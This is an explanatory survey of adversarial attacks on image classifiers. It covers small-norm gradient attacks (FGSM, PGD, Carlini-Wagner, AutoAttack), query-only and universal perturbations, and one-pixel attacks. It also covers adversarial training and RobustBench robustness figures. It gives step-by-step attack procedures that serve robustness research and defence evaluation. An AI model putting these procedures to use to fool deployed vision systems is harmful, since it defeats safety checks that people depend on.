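# Adversarial perturbations for vision models: small-norm, few-pixel, patch, semantic and rendered attacks

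## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how do the families differ?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene an image shows, that makes a vision model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is too faint to see. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that VGG-19, a 2014 image classifier, labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. Shifting each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range makes the model pick a different category, although a person sees the same bird. Other perturbations are easy to see, such as a printed sticker on a table or a school bus flipped onto its roof.

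*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) dates the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers crafted emails to get past spam filters. Interest in attacks on images grew rapidly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled neural networks with noise that people could not see. Attacks on vision models fall into five broad families: small changes to every pixel, large changes to a few pixels, visible patches, changes to colour or geometry that keep the content, and changes to a 3D scene before it is rendered.

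### From pixel values to a wrong answer

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 32×32 pixels therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

A classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns a score for each possible class. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which multiply their inputs by stored weights, add up the products, pass the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeat this over many layers. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores z into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its "confidence".

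The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of about 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each input value. If the slope for some pixel's red value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. The backpropagation algorithm computes all 3,072 slopes in one backward pass through the network.

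Training uses the same machinery on the weights. The images stay fixed, and the training program nudges the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and nudging the pixels to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set this out as a search. In slightly more general notation than theirs, the attacker's problem is:

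**maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)**

Here x is the original image, y its true class, L the loss and x′ the altered image, called an adversarial example. S(x) is the set of images the attacker may submit in place of x. The standard method repeatedly takes a short step in a direction that raises the loss and, if the step leaves S(x), moves back to the nearest point inside it, which is called projection. After enough rounds, the attacker checks whether the model's answer has changed.

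An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class and lowers the loss computed for that class. Some attacks swap the goal and the constraint by looking for the smallest change that alters the answer.

Adversarial attacks search for changes that increase the model's loss, which directs them toward failures that random noise could easily miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

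### Five permitted sets

All five families fit the line above. They differ in S(x).

| Family | What the attacker may change | Permitted set S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-norm | Every colour value, by a little | x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε |
| Few-pixel | A few pixels, to any colour | x + δ, where δ is zero outside at most d pixels |
| Patch | One region, to any pattern | x with that region replaced by a pattern p |
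| Semantic | The settings of an image transformation, such as a hue shift or a rotation | T(x; φ), with φ in a stated range |
| Rendered | The shape, pose, texture, lighting or camera of a 3D scene | R(φ), the image that a renderer makes from scene settings φ |

A small-norm attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image, but only within a tight limit on each. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) instead let the attacker change the colour of a single pixel by any amount. The attacker chooses five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour.

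In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) also dropped the limit on the perturbation's strength. They replaced part of the picture with a pattern of any colours, which they optimised over many images and positions at once so that the attacker need not know the picture in advance.

Semantic attacks can change every pixel by a large amount, but they must change the pixels together. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) shifts the hue of all pixels by one amount and their saturation by another, and leaves the brightness component unchanged, so the attack searches over only two numbers.

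In the rendered family, the attacker can change the scene that produces the image instead of editing its pixels. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) gave a renderer a 3D object's mesh and surface texture, a background, a camera and lights. They varied only the object's pose, which takes three numbers for rotation and three for position. The "original image" is the object rendered in a pose that the classifier classifies correctly.

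The families overlap. A single altered pixel is also a very small patch, and rotating a photograph is a bit like rotating the camera. Attackers can also combine families. Jordan and colleagues chained small pixel noise with small spatial warps, and proved that for images with both flat and high-contrast areas, the combination can produce images that neither change can produce alone.

All five families start from an original and perturb it. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) instead built unrecognisable images from a black canvas, and three standard classifiers assigned them to chosen classes with median confidence above 96%. These images fall outside the definition because they have no original to perturb.

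### Two datasets and four norms

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and researchers commonly resize them to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image.

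Researchers measure how small a change is with a norm, a rule that reduces the whole list of changes δ to a single number. The norm budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. Four norms are in common use, and they can be compared on two changes to a CIFAR-10 image: shifting every value up or down by 8/255, and turning a single black pixel white.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
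|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed values | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | about 96 | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length (square root of the summed squares) | about 1.74 | about 1.73 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | about 0.031 | 1 |

The L2 sizes almost match, because √3,072 × 8/255 happens to come out very near √3. The pictures look nothing alike, though. One has a faint disturbance all over and the other has a white dot. An L2 budget of 1.75 permits both changes, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits the faint disturbance and rules out the dot by a factor of about 32. (Few-pixel studies usually count pixels and not colour values, so for them the dot has size 1.)

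The L2 size of a perturbation also depends on the image's resolution, so an ε is hard to interpret without both the norm and the resolution. Shifting every value of a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, more than three times the figure for the CIFAR-10 image, even though each value changes by half as much.

*VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of defended and ordinary classifiers, uses the conventional budgets of 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10. Both changes in the table above have L2 norms more than three times that L2 limit.

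A perturbation budget only makes sense if the changes it allows don't change an image's correct label. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, noise with an L∞ norm of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Small budgets also exclude some barely visible changes, such as a slight rotation, which changes many pixel values a lot and so falls outside any small norm ball. This is one reason norms are only a rough proxy for what people notice.

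### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model and permitted changes, though Jordan and colleagues use the term for the permitted changes alone. The goal is targeted or untargeted error, and the permitted changes are S(x). The attacker's knowledge of the model determines how they can run the search.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and has two main ways to work without them.

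One option is to query the model by submitting images and reading the outputs. Some systems return a probability for every class. Others return only the top label, which makes the attack much slower. With probabilities, the attacker can estimate how the loss changes with one input value by raising and lowering that value slightly and comparing the two losses. Estimating each slope separately takes two queries per value, or 6,144 queries for a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. Alcorn and colleagues used this method on object pose, which they described with only nine numbers (they wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine), so 18 evaluations were enough. A permitted set with few adjustable values therefore takes few queries to search, while pixel-level attacks take more. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that white-box attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 generally converged within 100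 or 1,000 gradient steps, while it was not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000 queries.

The other way is a transfer attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute (surrogate) model and then uses it on the target. This works because a perturbation that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different design and training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, or attacking several surrogates at once. Guo and colleagues add a "grey-box" case in between, where the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights.

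White-box access is the right default for testing a defence, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within S(x) also withstands every black-box attack within S(x), and the reverse does not hold. This default also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Whether real attackers resemble this one is disputed, but a defence still needs a stated threat model, because without one no attack can count as showing that it fails.

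### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which is any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and a chosen wrong answer in a targeted one. Robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands attack. *RobustBench* (2020), which set up a public leaderboard of defended models, defines it as the fraction of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation.

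Nobody can try every perturbation in the set, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they have. That figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might break images that survived. A certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation in the set can change the answer for a given image. Counting the images with such a proof gives a lower bound, often far below the true value. To tighten the upper bound, the leaderboard runs AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks. *VanillaBench* still took its models and scores from that leaderboard in 2026.

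When a model is tested against several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% of images correctly classified. Robust accuracy is 60% if both attacks break the same images, but 20% if the sets they break don't overlap. Reporting the two results separately would not show this difference.

The attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it fail on 450 of those 900. The success rate is 50% over the correctly classified images, but 55% over all 1,000 if the 100 existing mistakes count as successes. Robust accuracy is 45% either way. Hosseini and Poovendran call an already misclassified image an adversarial example "with zero perturbation". This is consistent, but it credits the attacker with errors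 the model makes without an attack, which can greatly inflate the success rate on a weak model.

A third convention counts any change from the model's original answer as a success, whether or not that answer was correct. Su and colleagues used it in the best-known run of their one-pixel attack, on Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and reported success rates between 63.53% and 72.85% on three networks. On the original CIFAR-10 test set they used only correctly classified images, and the rates fell to between 22.60% and 35.20%. The counting rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Kaggle set includes blurred, clipped and otherwise damaged images, which are easier to attack, and the researchers slightly altered two of the networks between runs. Still, *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) repeated the attack on another network, again excluding images the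 network already misclassified, and reported 318 successes in 1,000 trials. That rate, 31.8%, is within the lower range.

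## How can tiny changes to every pixel change the answer?

Two groups published gradient-based attacks in 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, followed the slope of a classifier's score to disguise malicious PDF files and to make a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, used an optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network misclassify it. For every image and network they tried, they found such a change, and it was hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, so the weakness could not be specific to one network's weights.

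### One step along the gradient

Szegedy's optimiser was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Close to the original image x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss for the i-th colour value and δᵢ is the change to that value. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever happens to the others. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest at +ε when the slope is positive and at −ε when it is negative. So the best single step is:

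**x′ = x + ε · sign(g)**

The attacker then clips any colour that has left the 0-to-1 range. Only the signs of the slopes matter, and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of their absolute values. (With an L2 budget the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which spends more of the budget on pixels with steep slopes.)

A linear classifier shows why such small steps add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. An attacker with ε = 8/255 moves every value in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the attacker chooses each direction at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The first change turns the answer for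 an image with a score of −0.5 from "dog" to "cat", and the second essentially never does, although both have the same L∞ and L2 size.

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example used GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet classifier. The model labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Changing each colour value by 0.007 made the model label it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

### Stronger searches

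Real networks are not linear, so the slopes at x stop being accurate as the image moves away from x. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-and-project search that Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, recomputes them along the way:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
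4. Clip any total change beyond ±ε back to ±ε, and any colour outside 0 to 1 back into range.
5. Go back to step 2, usually for 10 to 100 rounds.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, if a value has already moved by +7/255, another step up would take it to +9/255, and clipping returns it to +8/255. Many values end up pinned at the limit this way. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say this pinning causes the coloured speckle that strong attacks leave at a budget of 16/255.

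PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that another run would rarely find a much higher loss, though a better search method might.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen class t. Their L2 attack solves:

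**minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)**

The term h is the amount by which the highest raw score among the other classes exceeds the raw score of class t, and it is zero once t is ahead. If the constant c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary, so the attacker finds a good value by binary search. To keep each colour value between 0 and 1 without clipping, Carlini and Wagner wrote it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimised w.

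Because Carlini and Wagner's attack used raw scores and didn't depend on the softmax, it succeeded on every image even against defensive distillation. That defence had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely by making the gaps between raw scores so large that the softmax probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, which left the cross-entropy loss with almost no slope to follow. Researchers now use the term gradient masking for defences like this, which hide a model's vulnerability without reducing it, and many later defences had the same flaw.

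Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such cases without hand-tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives its four parts:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and resumes from the best image so far.
- **Targeted APGD with a "difference of logits ratio" loss.** The loss divides the gap between two raw scores by the spread among the top scores. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, so the distillation trick does not work.
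- **Targeted FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, by repeatedly treating that boundary as flat and stepping to it.
- **Square Attack.** This one uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. *RobustBench*'s documentation shows part of the sequence on 50 CIFAR-10 images and a defended model from 2019. The model classified 46 of the 50 correctly before any attack. The first attack broke 19 of those, which lowered robust accuracy to 54%, and APGD with the ratio loss broke one of the remaining 27, which lowered it to 52%. Basic PGD had left it at 58%.

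The gap can be wider. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight.

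Even a sound attack can fail because of bad code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks and scored how close each one came to the best result any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A defender who tested a model with the second library would get a robustness estimate that was much too high.

AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy seem close to the true values for conventionally trained robust models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) presents an ensemble that beats AutoAttack in a quarter of the running time, but on several leading CIFAR-10 models the best attack combinations lowered robust accuracy by only a further 0.10 to 0.16 points.

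### Queries alone, and one perturbation for many images

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, needs only the scores a model returns. It first divides the image into vertical stripes and shifts the colours of each stripe up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by +ε or −ε at random, and submits the result to the model. The attack keeps the new square if the true class's lead over the other classes shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

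This works much better than estimating one slope at a time because a square changes many neighbouring pixels together, and the filters of an image network respond to neighbouring pixels. Every trial also uses the whole perturbation budget. The attack needed 73 queries on average on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05 per value.

Square Attack ignores gradients, so it is also a check for gradient masking. One 2020 defence on RobustBench had 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard AutoAttack run, but only 7.40% under 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD.

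A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues described the first method in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2016). Their algorithm starts with a pattern v of zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image plus v still gets its original answer, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would flip the answer, adds that change to v, and shrinks v back into the budget. It repeats this until v changes the answers for enough of the images. With an L∞ budget of 10/255, the patterns changed the answers for 78% to 94% of new ImageNet images on six networks of the time.

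Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested eight models that were 91% to 95% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Several universal patterns cut this to about 10%, and one left four of the models at exactly 10.00%, the accuracy a model would get by giving every image the same answer, since the ten classes are equally common. Other universal methods were much less effective, and one left accuracy between 56% and 75%.

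Universal perturbations would be easy to find for a linear classifier. Its slopes are its weights, which are the same for every image, so one pattern of signs is the best attack on all of them.

### Why are the models vulnerable?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave too much like linear functions, so small coordinated changes accumulate over thousands of inputs. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, since the step would be useless if the loss curved sharply. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear classifier that is confident only near examples it has learned. On handwritten digits with a large per-pixel budget of 0.25, the attack still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%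 in its mistakes.

This account has two problems. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that adding pixels also makes the ordinary score larger. In the example above, an image with ten times as many values would let the attacker move the score ten times as far, but a typical dog might then score −5 instead of −0.5. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the weakness, which depends on how the weights line up with the differences between real cats and real dogs. Some linear classifiers are hardly vulnerable.

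The loss is also not always close to linear, which is why PGD can find stronger attacks than FGSM. When developers train a model on one-step attacks to save time, it sometimes learns to resist only those attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, two fast training methods at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255 produced models that classified 62% to 80% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

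Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the sensitive directions come from faint patterns in photographs that predict the class. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, even though people don't see them and a small change can reverse them.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and then relabelled the image with that answer. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images, where guessing would get 10% right. The network got 63.3% right when the wrong classes had been picked at random. It got 43.7% right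 when every image of a class received the same wrong label (all dogs one label, all cats another), even though the visible content of the training images then pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that helps identify the chosen classes in ordinary images.

This also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs will learn some of the same faint patterns. It also helps explain why robust models lose some accuracy on clean images, since they have to stop using faint patterns that help classify those images.

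This explanation is incomplete, though. Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by constructing perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore just errors of a particular model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the fragile patterns are much less useful for other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. They also found that networks trained normally on "robust" features were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack. This suggests that cleaning the data is not enough.

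The two explanations mostly address different questions. Accumulation explains how a change of 8/255 to each pixel can have a large effect, and fragile features at least sometimes explain why the network is sensitive to changes in particular directions. Neither predicts how robust a given network will be.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in the usual min-max form, where θ stands for the network's weights:

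**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]**

S is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximization looks for the perturbation in S that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization trains the network on the perturbed images. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to lower it. If the inner search finds the true worst case, this update is in a direction that lowers the whole objective. If the search is weak, training can produce a network that defeats only that search, as in the one-step failures above.

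With ten PGD steps per batch, each training round takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss on the clean image for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. The size of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

The method protects against the perturbations that the developer chose for S, and protection against other families is a separate matter.

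### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench shows steady but slow progress on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
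| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of the gain since 2017 has come from applying the same min-max idea with more data and larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' model still leads, although *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse inserts operators that flatten small variations inside a trained network. When researchers attacked it with gradients that worked around those operators, its robust accuracy fell to 73.10%.

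On ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, a Swin-L vision transformer leads *RobustBench*'s published table with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed both models as the leaders in June 2026. But the leaderboard omits at least one much better ImageNet result. In 2024, researchers adversarially trained ViT-g, a giant vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. Their model beat the previous L∞ record of about 59.6% by 11.4 points, reaching roughly 71%.

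These models are less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5%, while the most robust one gets 93.68%. A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy by mixing a robust network with an ordinary one. The best such mixture on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

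Making robustness provable lowers accuracy on clean images far more. A certified CIFAR-10 network from 2020 classifies just 44.73% of clean images correctly. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy only to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest has this form:

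**loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. With perfect synthetic images, the formula's predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time.

The fits indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget, and a network with 79 million parameters did beat it by about a point. The 90% ceiling is less certain because it rests on extrapolating from about 10²¹ operations to 10³⁰.

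To see what the ceiling might mean, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions. The people got about 64% right, around 25 points below their accuracy on the clean versions. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very near the predicted ceiling.

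The team judged 727 of the images "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer matched what people saw. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class, and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. A budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for about 7% of CIFAR-10's small images. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

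Three judges from the research team are a very small sample. The attack targeted the network, and one that somehow targeted the judges might have fooled them more often. Still, the finding that some benchmark images have lost their label seems solid, because anyone can look at the pictures. It also means that 100% was never the right goal, though a large gap remains even on the valid images.

A few later defences report higher accuracy. *DIGN* (2026), a noise-based method, reports 76.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, 29 percentage points above a TRADES model of the same width. This gain is suspiciously large for a lightweight addition. *RobustBench* does not accept defences that use randomness during classification, because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the model much more robust.

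AutoAttack scores can greatly overstate the robustness of purification defences, which use an image generator to clean each picture before it is classified. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists one such defence at 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be a record, but at 48.83% under PGD.

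## How few pixels does an attacker need to change?

An attacker who can repaint pixels in any colour does not need to change many of them. The linear cat-or-dog classifier from the previous section has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 on each of 3,072 colour values. Repainting one pixel changes three of these values by at most 1 each, so it shifts the score by at most 0.03. Changing the label of an image with a score of −0.5 therefore requires repainting at least 17 of its 1,024 pixels. The weights in real networks vary much more in size, so fewer pixels can be enough, and for some images one is enough.

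Finding the right pixels is a harder search than PGD's, though. There are about 9 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, even before the attacker picks their colours. Gradients also help less, because they describe the effect of small changes, and this attack changes each chosen pixel by a large amount.

### Ranking pixels by their slopes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, still used slopes, but to decide which pixels to change. Their saliency-map attack is targeted. For a chosen wrong class t, it works out how each class's output F_j responds to each input value x_i, and scores the value like this:

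**S(i) = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|**

A pixel's score is zero if raising its value x_i would lower the output for class t or raise the total output for the other classes. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pixels, removes them from the list and recomputes the scores, as *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes. A second version of the map finds pixels to darken instead of brighten.

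The attack produced the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples* that it is slow, because every round needs the gradient of every class's output, not just the gradient of the loss.

### One pixel at a time

Su and colleagues used no slopes at all. Their one-pixel attack needs only the model's probabilities, and it works by trial and selection:

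1. Create 400 random candidates, each with the five numbers that set one pixel's position and colour.
2. Paint each candidate's pixel onto the image and record the probability that the model gives the target class.
3. Make 400 new candidates, each by combining three existing ones picked at random.
4. Compare each new candidate with the old one at the same place in the list, and keep the better of the two.
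5. Go back to step 3, for up to 100 generations. Stop early if the target class passes 50%.

This is differential evolution, a general-purpose search method. The standard rule for step 3 is:

**new = a + F · (b − c)**

Here a, b and c are the three existing candidates and F is a constant, set to 0.5. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the differences between them shrink and the search becomes finer. The paper has a plus sign in place of the minus, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, three candidates with a red value of 128 would produce 256, which is above the maximum of 255.

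A full run tests about 40,000 candidates out of the about 17 billion combinations of position and colour possible in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Network | Kaggle set, any wrong answer | Kaggle set, random search | Original test set, any wrong answer | Original test set, chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% | 4.93% |
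| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% | 6.00% |

The rates in the first column are the best known but the least trustworthy. They are inflated by images the model already misclassified and by damaged images, and an attack counted as a success if at least one of nine separate targeted runs worked. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of images in the stated sample of 500 (68.71% would be 343.55 images), whereas the untargeted rates on the original test set do. Those later rates are the better estimate, although the targeted runs, and possibly the untargeted ones, used a smaller search, with 300 candidates and 50 generations. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer failed about 19 times in 20.

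The random baseline is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues describe it as 100 random pixels per image but also write that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is right, nearly half the images in the all-convolutional test were so close to a decision boundary that an attack needed hardly any searching, and part of the evolutionary search's lead of 19 to 48 points came from trying many more candidates.

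On the Kaggle set, allowing three pixels instead of one raised untargeted success on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%, and targeted success from 19.82% to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates on the same set were 86.34% and 44.00%. It is unclear whether the two extra pixels helped, because the five-pixel test used the same network according to the paper's text, but Network in Network according to the table's caption.

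Su and colleagues compare their one-pixel attack with an earlier local-search attack that had a success rate of about 98% when changing 30 to 33 pixels. They write in the table's caption that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but the table lists success rates of 31.40% and 35.20% for their attack.

One-pixel attacks also require many model evaluations and change the pixel's colour a lot. The average number of evaluations per success ranged from 12,400 on Network in Network to 25,600 on the ImageNet network. The attacks changed each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 158, on a scale of 0 to 255.

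### The same pixel in a bigger picture

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.1% of it. Su and colleagues resized their ImageNet images to 227×227, or 51,529 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.002% of each. An attacker would have to change about 50 pixels in one of these images to alter the same share of it as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

The reported success rate on ImageNet was 16.04% on a sample of 150 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%. The target was AlexNet, a 2012 design that classified only 57.26% of clean images correctly. The attack also had the same number of evaluations as on CIFAR-10 to search fifty times as many positions. The drop from CIFAR-10 therefore can't be attributed to resolution alone, because a more thorough search might have found more successes and a more accurate network might have allowed fewer.

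### How can one pixel reach the answer?

Image networks mostly use small filters that each process a window of neighbouring values. With 3×3 filters, one changed pixel affects up to 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third. After about 16 such layers, a pixel in the middle of a 32×32 image can affect every position.

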